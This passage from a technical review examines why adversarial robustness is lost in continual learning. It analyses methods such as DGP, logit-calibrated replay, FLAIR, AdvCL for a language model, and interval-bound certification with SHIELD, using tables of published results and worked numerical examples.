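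To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run EWC at several strengths, with and without the defence. If EWC worked much less well with the defence than without it, even at the best strength, that would be strong evidence of a real conflict. They could also measure the angle between the gradients of the two penalties during training. An angle above 90 degrees would mean that a small step to reduce one penalty increases the other.

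### The loss surface loses its flatness around old images

Adversarial training tends to make the loss surface flat around the training images, so that a small change to the pixels has little effect. Cho and colleagues studied what happens to this flatness when the model learns new tasks. For a small change δ, a second-order approximation of the network's output is

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)^{\mathsf T}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H(x)\,\delta.$$

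The gradient ∇f gives the slope at the image, and the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature. If both are small, no small δ can change the output much. Cho and colleagues define gradient forgetting (GF) as the average change in the slope on old test images since the model learned their task:

$$\mathrm{GF}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\,\lVert\nabla f_T(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\rVert_2.$$

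Here D_i is the test set for task i, f_i is the model just after learning that task, and f_T is the final model. Hessian forgetting (HF) is defined the same way for the curvature. The robustness figures in this table come from PGD-20 on Split-CIFAR10, with no stored examples.

| Method with adversarial training | GF | HF | Robust accuracy at the end | Robust backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
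| Plain sequential training | 1.641 | 2.184 | 16.30% | −72.4 |
| LwF | 1.553 | 2.003 | 16.31% | −72.7 |
| SI | 1.578 | 2.119 | 15.54% | −67.8 |
| EWC | 1.834 | 2.841 | 8.47% | −59.0 |
| LwF-MC | 0.994 | 1.204 | 15.85% | −34.1 |

LwF-MC changed the surface least and forgot the least robustness. EWC does not fit this correlation, since it had the largest changes in slope and curvature but forgot less than plain training. LwF-MC and plain training finished within half a point of each other in robustness, so a smaller change does not guarantee a more robust model.

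GF and HF measure change, which can be an improvement or a loss. In the two-input classifier, the gradient of the score is w. When the weights go from (1, 0) to (1, 5), the change has length 5 and the classifier loses its robustness on x. The reverse update has the same length but restores the robustness. Cho and colleagues plot the loss surface before and after later training and find that their method keeps it flatter than iCaRL does, but the numbers in the table don't show on their own that the surface became steeper.

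Ru and colleagues used cosine similarity to track gradients on images from the first task. This measure has the opposite weakness, because it detects changes in direction but not in length. A gradient that grows to six times its length without changing direction still gets a perfect score. A more direct measure would divide the correct class's lead by the slope of that lead, as AutoAttack's FAB component does to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. For the two-input classifier, this distance falls from 1/1 = 1 to 1/6 ≈ 0.17 after the update, which is within the budget of 0.2.

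The decline in flatness is therefore closely related to the growing sensitivity that GPM fails to prevent. Cho and colleagues add curvature, which matters when the slope at the image stays small but the surface rises sharply a little further away.

### Does new training attack old knowledge?

Peng, Zhang and colleagues argued in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (October 2025) that training on a new task acts like an adversarial attack on what the network learned before. This attack changes the weights rather than the images.

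After a network has learned a task well, most small changes to its weights hardly affect the loss on that task, but changes in a few directions raise it sharply. Peng and colleagues found these directions from the Hessian of the old-task loss with respect to the weights, then measured how much of the new-task update lay along them. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay along the most sensitive 0.06% of directions, compared with about 0.06% expected for a random update.

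The alignment measure α is the damage from an update divided by the average damage from random updates of the same length. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and its old-task loss is curved in only one direction. On average, a random update has a thousandth of its squared length in that direction. An update with a tenth of its squared length there does a hundred times as much damage, so its α is 100. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, alignment multiplied the damage by about a thousand.

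Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the old weights. Training on the first task leaves weight matrices with low rank, which roughly means that they pass on signals in a few directions and suppress the rest. The new task's gradients and the calculations that determine the old task's sensitive directions both pass through these matrices, so both end up in the same small set of directions, where they are much more likely to align. Similar data can't fully explain the alignment, because it also appeared when the old task was image classification and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

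For networks without activation functions, they derive an approximate lower limit on α at the first step of new training:

$$\alpha\gtrsim\frac{\dim\theta}{2\,\dim x\cdot \mathrm{erank}\big(\Sigma^{2(1-1/L)}\big)}.$$

L is the number of layers, Σ holds the singular values of the correlation between the old task's inputs and outputs, and erank is the effective rank, a soft count of how many of those values matter. With one layer, the exponent is zero, so all directions count equally. If every layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the limit is 10,000/(2 × 100 × 100) = 0.5. With two layers and an effective rank of 5, the limit is 20,000/(2 × 100 × 5) = 20. More layers increase the exponent, which makes the largest singular values dominate and lowers the effective rank further.

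These results concern the old-task loss on unaltered data after the weights have changed, so they don't show that the model becomes easier to fool with altered inputs. For the two-input classifier with a logistic loss and the single old input (1, 0), the loss is curved only in the direction (1, 0) of weight space. The update (0, 5) is at right angles to this direction, so its alignment is zero and the old loss doesn't change, but the classifier is no longer robust on that input. A training method could therefore remove all the alignment that Peng and colleagues describe, and the model could still lose its protection against input attacks.

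The idea could be extended to robustness by measuring the alignment again with the loss on attacked images instead of the old-task loss. If new-task updates also aligned with the directions in which that loss is sensitive, low-rank weights would help explain why robustness disappears so quickly.

### Which causes have researchers tested by intervention?

Several studies changed training in a way that should weaken a proposed cause, then measured the effect on robustness. Each arrow in the table below runs from the result without the change to the result with it. The first row uses AutoAttack, and the others use PGD-20.

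| Cause and change to training | Study and benchmark | Points lost on earlier tasks | Just learned | End of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: constrain it as well as the outputs | Ru and colleagues, Permuted MNIST | 11 → 1 | 80.3% → 82.5% | 70.4% → 81.6% |
| Push on old classes: reduce their share of the softmax | Mi and colleagues, Split-CIFAR10 | 65.0 → 21.8 | at most 67.7% → at most 36.0% | 15.7% → 18.6% |
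| Poor attack directions: also leave easily attacked images out of the buffer | Mi and colleagues, Split-CIFAR10 | 21.8 → 9.6 | at most 36.0% → at most 27.5% | 18.6% → 19.8% |
| Push on old classes: apply the label loss to new classes only, and distil the old outputs | Cho and colleagues, Split-CIFAR10 | 72.4 → 28.4 | 74.2% → 39.3% | 16.3% → 16.6% |
| Loss of flatness: also preserve the difference between clean and attacked outputs | Cho and colleagues, Split-CIFAR10 | 28.4 → 22.1 | 39.3% → 36.1% | 16.6% → 18.4% |

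The evidence is strongest for sensitivity. Constraining it removed nearly all the robust forgetting on Permuted MNIST, while clean accuracy hardly changed. But the extra constraint also restricts how much the weights can move. The missing control is to protect the same number of randomly chosen directions, which would show whether sensitivity itself made the difference. On Split-CIFAR100, constraining sensitivity added only 2.2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack and lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points.

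Reducing the push on old classes cut robust forgetting by more than half in both studies, but final robust accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. The models forgot less partly because they were less robust on new tasks when they first learned them. These changes also weaken the push from unaltered images, so they don't isolate the contribution of adversarial examples.

Cho and colleagues tested the flatness explanation by measuring both flatness and robust accuracy. Their added term reduced GF from 0.964 to 0.582 and HF from 1.139 to 0.665, and final robust accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The evidence that poor attack directions are a cause is weaker. Filtering the buffer added 1.2 points, but the published similarities with the joint model cover only the filter and the softmax change together, so it isn't clear that the filter improved the directions.

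Peng and colleagues tested their explanation by also blocking the alignment that arises when errors pass backwards through the network. Adding this step to existing gradient-projection methods reduced forgetting by 8.1% and improved final performance by 5.9%. The result supports their account of ordinary forgetting, but the link between that account and input attacks remains an analogy. Nobody has tested the conflict between EWC and input gradient regularisation by intervention, and the only evidence for it is the similarity between accuracy curves.

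## Which purpose-built methods keep more of the robustness?

Several groups have designed training methods to preserve robustness across a sequence of tasks. These methods usually gain a few points over the best direct combination of standard methods, but outside the two MNIST benchmarks, the remaining gap to the defended baseline is mostly much larger than this gain.

### Double Gradient Projection

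Ru and colleagues built Double Gradient Projection (DGP) by adding the sensitivity condition from the previous section to the one that GPM already enforces. For every layer l, a weight change has to satisfy both:

$$X^{l}\,\Delta W^{l}=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial X^{l}}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^{l}=0.$$

The second condition depends on the first, which keeps the same units switched on for old images. The networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so a unit that is switched off contributes nothing to the network's sensitivity. If old images switched on different units, the network's sensitivity on those images would change even with the second condition in place.

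After each task, the program does the following for every shared layer:

1. It passes a sample of the task's images through the network and records the layer's inputs, Xˡ. It then removes the part of Xˡ that lies along directions already in the layer's store, P.
2. As in GPM, it applies a singular value decomposition, which gives each direction a singular value λ, a measure of how much of Xˡ lies along it. The program adds the largest few to the store, taking just enough to reach a threshold α:

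$$\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_i\lambda_i^2.$$

3. It repeats both steps with the derivatives ∂Xˡ/∂X in place of Xˡ.

While the model trains on the next task, with the defence still on, the program replaces the gradient G for each layer's weights with

$$G - P P^{\mathsf T} G,$$

which removes everything along the stored directions. DGP doesn't need to keep any old images, only these directions.

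A higher threshold makes the method store more directions for each task, which leaves less freedom for later tasks. Suppose the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, so their squares are 100, 9 and 1. The first direction accounts for 91% of the sum of the squares, and the first two account for 99.1%. The method therefore stores two directions at a threshold of 0.95 and all three at 0.999. On the MNIST benchmarks, Ru and colleagues set a higher threshold for the derivatives (0.999) than for the layer inputs.

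The derivatives take up a lot of space because each image has one row for every pixel. For 300 MNIST images and a layer with 256 inputs, the matrix has 235,200 rows. Ru and colleagues therefore sum the rows for each image before the decomposition, which leaves 300 rows and requires hundreds of times less computation.

This summed version gives a weaker guarantee because it preserves only the sum of an output's slopes over all the pixels, which is its response when every pixel brightens by the same amount. An attacker can raise some pixels and lower others. Suppose a classifier has weights (1, 0, 0) and the old input is (1, 0, 0). Updating the weights to (1, 5, −5) keeps both the score on this input and the sum of the slopes at 1, so it satisfies both conditions. But an attacker with a budget of 0.25 could lower the score by 0.25 before the update and can lower it by 2.75 afterwards. Ru and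 colleagues report that the weaker guarantee was enough in their experiments, but they didn't compare it with the full version.

Each task has its own first layer because, as the previous section explained, the second condition would completely freeze a shared one. This matters more on MNIST than on Split-CIFAR100. In the MNIST network, the first layer holds about 75% of the weights used for any one task, and later training never changes them. On Split-CIFAR100, the task-specific first and last layers together hold less than 1%, so nearly everything the model learns has to be preserved in shared weights. Ru and colleagues gave the competing methods the same private layers, so the comparison is fair.

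The table compares DGP with GPM, the best of the direct combinations. Both use input gradient regularisation as the defence. The figures for just-learned tasks come from the identity derived earlier.

| Benchmark | Method | AutoAttack, just learned | AutoAttack, end | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | GPM | 80.3% | 70.4% | 97.2% |
| Permuted MNIST | DGP | 82.5% | 81.6% | 97.6% |
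| Rotated MNIST | GPM | 77.8% | 68.8% | 97.1% |
| Rotated MNIST | DGP | 79.8% | 81.6% | 98.1% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | GPM | 46.1% | 34.4% | 53.7% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | DGP | 47.4% | 36.6% | 48.0% |

On Permuted MNIST, DGP scores 81.6%, which is 11 points higher than GPM and the same as plain training scores on tasks it has just learned, so at these small budgets there is no lost robustness left to recover. On Rotated MNIST, the model becomes slightly more robust on old tasks as it learns new ones, probably because neighbouring rotations are so similar.

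On Split-CIFAR100, DGP's gain over GPM is only 2.2 points. DGP finishes 11 points below its own just-learned baseline and 14 below the 50.8% of plain training. Its larger lead under FGSM, 67.2% to 58.2%, isn't usable evidence, because all eight methods on this benchmark have higher published accuracy under FGSM than on unaltered images, which a working attack should not produce.

Ru and colleagues suspect that DGP's clean accuracy on Split-CIFAR100 is lower because the extra directions it stores leave too little room for new tasks. A layer with 256 inputs has only 256 directions, and new tasks cannot use the stored ones. The figures only partly support this explanation. DGP's clean accuracy on newly learned tasks is 59.7%, three points below GPM's, which accounts for about half of the final difference in clean accuracy. The rest comes from forgetting, since DGP loses 13 points of clean accuracy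 on earlier tasks and GPM loses 10.

More protection shouldn't lead to more forgetting, but DGP has a step that removes protection. When the store is full, the program decomposes the stored directions and discards the least important. It is unclear how it ranks them, because the projection formula requires directions of equal length at right angles to each other, and a matrix made of such directions has equal singular values. A longer sequence of tasks would trigger this step more often, and nobody has published results for DGP on more than ten tasks.

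DGP also worked with single-step adversarial training on Permuted MNIST, where GEM and GPM failed under PGD and AutoAttack. Ru and colleagues reported these results only as curves and described DGP's advantage as larger than with input gradient regularisation. They didn't test DGP with multi-step adversarial training, the defence used in most of the other studies.

### Logit calibration and robustness-aware replay

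Mi and colleagues add two components to replay. Anti-forgettable logit calibration reduces the downward push that attacked images of new classes exert on old classes. Robustness-aware experience replay changes which images go into the buffer.

Calibration subtracts a number vᵢ from the model's raw output hᵢ for each class before the program calculates the loss:

$$h_i^{\text{lc}} = h_i - v_i,\qquad v_i=-\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}-\alpha_i.$$

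nᵢ is the number of images of class i currently available for training. Old classes have only their few stored images, so they get a larger v and their outputs fall relative to the new ones. The constant α, set to 3.5, widens the difference. It can't apply equally to every class, because subtracting the same number from all the outputs changes nothing. A higher α reduced forgetting in their tests, so it presumably applies to the current classes.

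In the earlier example with cats, ships and lorries, an attack had given a lorry image the outputs 1, 0 and 1, and the training step then pushed the "cat" output down with a strength of 0.42. If the buffer holds 100 cats and the new task has 5,000 lorries, calibration lowers "cat" by log(5,000/100) = 3.9 relative to "lorry", even without α. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.014, and so does the strength of the push. For a stored cat image with the same outputs, calibration instead raises the downward push on "lorry" from 0.42 to 0.72 and the upward push on "cat" from 0.58 to 0.99.

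Training put the old classes at a disadvantage, so the model had to learn higher uncalibrated outputs for them to compensate. It uses these uncalibrated outputs at test time.

The network has outputs for all classes from the start, including those that haven't appeared in training yet. For these, nᵢ is zero and the formula would give an infinite v, so Mi and colleagues use the average v of the classes that have appeared so far. They call this adjustment the future prior.

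The selection rule for the buffer uses information that adversarial training already produces. During the ten-step attack on each training image, the program counts the number of steps, k, at which the model gives the wrong answer. Only images with k below 5 can enter the buffer, and the program picks among them at random. The idea is that images with a high k lie close to the decision boundary and represent their class badly. The whole method adds two seconds to an epoch of standard adversarial training, which goes from 356 to 358 seconds, while an epoch of joint training takes 1,787 seconds.

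The following table gives AutoAttack accuracy in the class-incremental setting for experience replay, with and without the method. All values are percentages.

| Benchmark | Examples stored | Adversarial training | With the method | TRADES | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10 | 200 | 16.94 | 18.16 | 15.53 | 18.35 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 5,120 | 26.69 | 30.49 | 16.18 | 21.98 |
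| Split-CIFAR100 | 500 | 5.54 | 6.68 | 5.11 | 7.50 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 2,000 | 7.01 | 9.16 | 5.01 | 11.02 |
| Split-Tiny-ImageNet | 5,120 | – | – | 2.21 | 2.79 |

The method improves every row slightly. With 200 examples on Split-CIFAR10, its best result is 1.4 points above the best direct combination, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across the three runs. That result is still below the 20% that a model could reach on the last task alone. Under PGD-20, the attack with a joint-training figure, the method reaches 19.85% with 200 examples and 31.31% with 5,120, compared with 50.93% for joint training.

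When the model is given the task identity, the method comes much closer to joint training. With TRADES and 5,120 examples, it scores 69.25% under PGD-20, about five points above the best direct combination and five below joint training (74.63%). With 200 examples, the best version with TRADES scores 59.41%, below X-DER with plain adversarial training (60.83%). Adding the method to X-DER raises its score to 61.68%.

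The ablation experiments used TRADES with 200 examples on Split-CIFAR10. All four columns show accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-20.

| Parts in use | Robust, class-incremental | Robust, task-incremental | Clean, class-incremental | Clean, task-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.72 | 51.33 | 22.42 | 78.79 |
| Calibration | 18.58 | 53.64 | 37.88 | 81.66 |
| Calibration and selection | 19.81 | 55.71 | 37.45 | 78.13 |
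| Both, with the future prior | 19.85 | 59.41 | 43.34 | 82.59 |

Calibration accounts for most of the class-incremental gain. The future prior leaves class-incremental robustness unchanged but raises forgetting on attacked images from 9.6 to 30.8 points, so the model learns new tasks more robustly and then loses that added robustness.

In the *Supplementary Materials*, Mi and colleagues also tried the selection rule without calibration. It did not improve class-incremental robustness (15.50%) but raised task-incremental robustness from 51.33% to 59.50%. A much looser rule did equally well (59.88%) by excluding only images with a k of 10, which the model got wrong at every step of the attack. The benefit may therefore come from leaving out images that the model can't classify in the first place. How far the other images are from the decision boundary seems to matter little.

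The method produced its largest gain with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the class-incremental setting, using replay with adversarial training and 200 examples, adding the method raised the transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.71% to 30.24%. The same change raised ResNet18's accuracy by 1.2 points, and ResNet18 needed 5,120 examples to exceed 30%. In the task-incremental setting, the transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.78% to 57.62%.

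The supplement doesn't explain the tenfold difference between the two networks. The transformer experiment covers only one benchmark and one buffer size. It has no ablation to show which part of the method helped and no joint-training reference to show how far the model remains from its baseline.

### FLAIR: preserving the response to an attack

Cho and colleagues call their method FLAIR, short for flatness-preserving adversarial incremental learning for robustness. It works with or without a buffer. When a new task begins, the program keeps a frozen copy of the previous model, $f_{t-1}$, and trains the new one, $f_t$, on attacked images x̃ with a loss of three terms:

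$$L=\mathrm{BCE}\big([f_t(\tilde x)]_{\text{new}},\,y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{BCE}\big([f_t(\tilde x)]_{\text{old}},\,f_{t-1}(\tilde x)\big)+\beta\,D\big(\Delta f_t,\,\Delta f_{t-1}\big).$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the yes-or-no loss that LwF-MC also uses. The first term trains the model on the new labels and involves only the outputs for new classes. Training on an attacked image of a lorry therefore can't lower the "cat" output through this term, however much the attack has raised it. With a softmax loss, the same training would lower the "cat" output while distillation acted to keep it unchanged. Cho and colleagues attribute the poor results of the direct combinations that use distillation to this conflict.

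The second term, distillation, trains the new model to give the same outputs for old classes as the previous model when both receive the same attacked image. LwF-MC, the nearest standard method, makes this comparison on unaltered images.

The third term deals with the loss of flatness. Δf is the difference between a model's outputs on the attacked and the unaltered image, and D measures how far apart the two models' values of Δf are, for instance with the KL divergence. Suppose the previous model's "cat" output on some image falls from 2.0 to 1.4 under attack. The third term does not penalise the new model if its output falls from 2.5 to 1.9, because the drop is the same. By the second-order approximation from the previous section, matching the drop matches a combination of slope and curvature, so the program doesn't have to calculate the Hessian, which would take a great deal of computation.

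For each image, the match holds only along the direction the attack used. Without a buffer, it is also limited to images from the new task. The slopes on old images could still change freely, but in practice they changed less, as the figures for gradient and Hessian forgetting showed.

A version called FLAIR+ makes up for the shortage of training images with stronger data augmentation (automatically chosen combinations of rotations, colour changes and similar alterations). The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in the class-incremental setting, with a budget of 8/255.

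| Benchmark | Examples stored | Best direct combination | FLAIR | FLAIR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10 | 0 | 16.32% | 17.02% | 20.46% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 0 | 6.54% | 8.59% | 10.20% |
| Split-SVHN | 0 | 9.10% | 15.96% | 27.21% |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 2,000 | 27.10% | 27.65% | 30.06% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 2,000 | 8.68% | 13.45% | 14.43% |
| Split-SVHN | 2,000 | 26.68% | 29.77% | 40.10% |

FLAIR+ leads in every comparison, by 3 to 18 points. Some of that lead comes from its augmentation, which the competing methods didn't have. On Split-CIFAR10 with 2,000 examples, FLAIR without augmentation is only half a point ahead of I-AdaAD.

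In the ablation on Split-CIFAR10 without a buffer, augmentation alone gave 16.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as plain adversarial training (16.27%). Adding it to the method's other two parts raised accuracy from 17.02% to 20.46%. Better training images apparently help little unless the model retains some of what it learned. Strong direct combinations, such as iCaRL or I-AdaAD, might have gained as much from the same augmentation.

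The identity shows where the improvement comes from. The figures are for PGD-20 with 2,000 stored examples, and the baseline is adversarial training on the new task's images plus the stored ones.

| Benchmark | Adversarial training, just learned → end | FLAIR+, just learned → end |
|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10 | 71.8% → 24.3% | 43.3% → 33.4% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 33.6% → 7.3% | 25.6% → 18.0% |
| Split-SVHN | 67.6% → 22.5% | 46.5% → 44.3% |

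FLAIR+ starts with much lower robustness on each new task but keeps most of it, including 95% on SVHN. The lower start isn't entirely a disadvantage, because part of a high score on a newly learned task comes from bias towards the newest classes, and FLAIR+ is less biased towards them.

On Split-CIFAR10, FLAIR+ is 17.6 points below Mi and colleagues' jointly trained model. LUCIR, the best direct combination under PGD-20, is 21.7 points below, so FLAIR+ closes about a fifth of the gap. The true gap is probably wider, because the jointly trained model used only random cropping and flipping and would likely have gained from stronger augmentation too.

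FLAIR+ also compares well with calibrated replay. It reaches 30.06% accuracy under AutoAttack with 2,000 stored images, while the best ResNet18 result from Mi and colleagues is 30.49% with 5,120. No study has compared the two methods directly.

### Two earlier methods

Chen and colleagues (2022) made what Mi and colleagues describe as the first attempt to preserve adversarial robustness in continual learning. They combined adversarial training with LwF and a large amount of unlabelled data. LwF's distillation needs only the previous model's outputs as targets, so any unlabelled image can stand in for the missing old data, none of which has to be stored. Their main source of extra images was the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, which its owners have since withdrawn over privacy concerns, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment as published.

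A year later, Bai and colleagues (2023) proposed Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation (TABA) to make better use of a small buffer. It selects stored images and augments them with Mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. The model trains on new, stored and blended images together. The loss resembles FLAIR's first two terms, but for the old classes it trains the new model to match, on an attacked image, the previous model's outputs on the unaltered image.

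Bai and colleagues released no code for boundary augmentation, so Cho and colleagues wrote their own version and warn that its results may differ from the original. With 2,000 stored examples, it scored 24.18% under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR10, 7.16% on Split-CIFAR100 and 12.03% on SVHN. iCaRL, which has nearly the same loss but no blended images, scored between one and five points higher on all three. If their version is faithful, boundary augmentation doesn't improve on a well-tuned direct combination.

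### AdvCL: the same problem in a language model

The methods so far are all for image classifiers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced AdvCL for language models in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, on six tasks in sequence: detecting anger in tweets, naming emotions, sorting news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, summarising articles and writing headlines. They froze the model's own weights and trained only LoRA modules, small sets of additional weights, on 2,000 examples per task.

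PGD needs some adaptation for text, because nobody can change a word by 1%. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack adds a change Δ to the embeddings of the whole text and leaves the words alone:

$$\Delta^{(k)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\Delta^{(k-1)}+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\Big).$$

g is the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ, and K is the number of steps. The budget ε limits the total length of Δ (its l2 norm) rather than each number separately. With this step size, the attack reaches the edge of its budget only if every step goes in the same direction, so more steps don't necessarily make it stronger. In training, AdvCL uses a single step.

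AdvCL has three modules:

- **Intra-Smooth** is adversarial training on embeddings. It attacks a quarter of each batch and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.
- **Proto-Clip** keeps a running average of the model's internal representations of the current task's texts, called the task's prototype. It adds a penalty when a text's cosine similarity to the prototype exceeds 0.8, so that the representations don't become too specialised.
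- **Inter-Align** uses the attack procedure for another purpose. It looks for the change to the embeddings that moves a text's representation towards the previous task's prototype, and trains the model on the altered text with its correct label. The aim is to bring the two tasks' representations closer together.

Together they add about 37.5% to the computation, and AdvCL stores only the prototypes from earlier tasks.

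Liu and colleagues tested robustness with five attacks: PGD with 5 steps, PGD with 10 steps, FGSM, random noise, and an attack that changes the text itself with synonyms and typing errors. The scores below combine accuracy on the four classification tasks with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, on the two writing tasks.

| Training | Average over five attacks | Backward transfer under attack | Unattacked |
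|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 37.47 | −7.52 | 55.21 |
| + Intra-Smooth | 43.23 | −1.68 | 55.90 |
| + Proto-Clip | 36.24 | −7.87 | 55.29 |
| + Inter-Align | 39.33 | −3.46 | 55.36 |
| + all three (AdvCL) | 44.22 | −0.40 | 56.64 |
| Replay | 40.85 | −1.81 | 55.61 |
| Replay + Intra-Smooth | 45.75 | −0.93 | 57.89 |

AdvCL's final score is within half a point of its calculated baseline of 44.6, the score just after learning each task. Even plain sequential training lost only 7.5 points on earlier tasks, so there was less loss to prevent than in the image experiments. The frozen weights probably explain much of why the loss was small.

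Most of the gain comes from Intra-Smooth, a standard defence. Proto-Clip and Inter-Align together add one more point, and with 200 test examples per task, a difference of that size could be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues changed the order of the tasks and tested with PGD, the two modules together produced a larger gain, from 39.63 to 42.12, but each module alone left the model less robust than plain training.

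The last row of the table shows a standard defence combined directly with replay. This combination beats AdvCL by 1.5 points under attack and 1.3 points without an attack, and it stores only 40 examples from each earlier task. AdvCL's advantage is that it needs no stored text.

It is also unclear how much protection these scores represent against a real attacker. Liu and colleagues looked up the nearest token for each embedding altered by one-step PGD and recovered the original text unchanged on all six tasks. Someone who can only type text into the model therefore could not carry out this attack. Of the five attacks, only the one with synonyms and typing errors uses inputs that a person could type, and an average over all five can't show how well AdvCL resists it.

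## Can robustness on earlier tasks be guaranteed instead of only tested?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find changes that a weaker one missed. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a particular image. When the proof fails, the image may still be robust, because the method of proof may be too crude. The share of test images with both a right answer and a certificate, known as verified accuracy, is therefore a lower limit:

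$$\text{verified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, provided all three refer to the same weights, test images and attack budget. If an attack leaves 63% accuracy and certificates cover 55% of the images, the true value is between 55% and 63%, and no future attack with that budget can push accuracy on those images below 55%.

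A certificate applies to one set of weights. After the model learns another task, someone has to recompute the certificates for the old images or prove that the update couldn't have invalidated those certificates.

### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues applied to robust training in 2018, sends a whole box of inputs through the network instead of a single image. The box contains every image within the budget. For each value in the network, the program keeps a midpoint μ and a radius r, and at each layer it calculates new ones:

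$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

W and b are the layer's weights and biases, and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The layer's outputs must then lie between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. If the activation function never decreases, as with ReLU, the program applies it to both ends of the range.

Suppose the input is (0.6, 0.2), the budget is 0.05, and a layer computes h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂. The midpoints are 0.4 and 0.8, and both radii are 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and h₂ between 0.7 and 0.9. ReLU doesn't change these ranges because they are positive. Suppose also that the network's score for "cat" is h₁ + h₂ and its score for "dog" is always 0.9. The cat score has a midpoint of 1.2 and a radius of 0.2, so it can't fall below 1.0. The network's answer is therefore certified, because "cat" scores higher than "dog" for every input within the budget.

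| Budget | Lowest cat score according to IBP | Lowest cat score in reality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Robust and certified |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Robust but not certified |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.8 | An attack succeeds |

IBP is too pessimistic here because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if both could reach their lowest values at once, although an attacker has to raise x₂ to minimise h₁ and lower it to minimise h₂. The cat score equals 2x₁, so no attack works below a budget of 0.15, but IBP certifies only budgets below 0.075. This looseness, known as the wrapping effect, can build up from layer to layer.

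A network trained in the usual way may therefore get few certificates even if it is fairly robust. IBP training deals with this by including the bounds in the loss. The program takes the lowest possible output for the true class and the highest possible output for every other class, written together as ẑ, and minimises

$$L_{\text{IBP}}=\kappa\,H(y,\hat y)+(1-\kappa)\,H\big(y,\mathrm{softmax}(\hat z)\big).$$

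The first term is the loss on the unaltered image, and κ sets the balance between the two terms. Calculating the bounds takes about two passes through the network, so checking certificates for every old task after every new one would take much less compute than rerunning AutoAttack.

### How SHIELD holds on to earlier networks

SHIELD, by Krukowski and colleagues, combines IBP with continual learning. They describe it as the first certifiably robust continual-learning method. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. For each task t, the hypernetwork takes a short list of trainable numbers, the embedding eₜ, and produces all the weights of a classifier. The embeddings contain 24 to 512 numbers, depending on the benchmark.

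After each task, the program freezes that task's embedding. While the hypernetwork learns task c, a penalty discourages it from changing the weights it generates for earlier tasks:

$$L_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{c-1}\sum_{t=1}^{c-1}\big\lVert \mathcal H(e_t;\Phi^{*})-\mathcal H(e_t;\Phi)\big\rVert^2.$$

Φ stands for the hypernetwork's current weights and Φ* for its weights before task c. The calculation needs no old images.

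This penalty protects the weights, whereas GPM protects a classifier's outputs on old data. In the two-input example, GPM allows the update (0, 5), but this penalty would count its full squared length, 25. If the generated weights didn't change at all, every old certificate would remain valid.

IBP training doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. When Krukowski and colleagues replaced the hypernetwork with EWC and kept the rest of the training, clean accuracy fell from 97.96% to 58.77% on Permuted MNIST and from 67.45% to 15.97% on Split-CIFAR100. They didn't report robustness for this version.

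Storing a separate certified classifier for each task would be simpler, would preserve every certificate exactly, and would take less space in these experiments. The hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 50 or 100 units, so it needs at least 50 weights to generate each classifier weight, while ten separate classifiers would need only ten, one per task. A compact version of SHIELD for Permuted MNIST has 2.8 million trainable weights, about five times as many as ten stored copies of its classifier. The hypernetwork might still help if tasks benefit from sharing what they learn, but the published tables include no comparison with separately trained classifiers.

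### Interval MixUp

Large boxes make IBP training unstable, so Krukowski and colleagues shrink some of them. Interval MixUp blends two training images in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, then draws a box around the blend with radius

$$\varepsilon'=|2\lambda-1|\,\varepsilon.$$

A blend of 90% cat and 10% dog gets a box with 80% of the full radius. An equal blend gets no box, because it is as far as possible from both original images. The loss for "cat" is weighted by λ and the loss for "dog" by 1 − λ. This is meant to place the decision boundary between the classes, well away from real images.

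The program draws λ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most boxes stay fairly large. With the settings for Split-CIFAR100, the average radius is about 73% of the full radius. The program uses these smaller boxes only in training, and a test image must still be certified for the full budget.

### Accuracy under attack on four benchmarks

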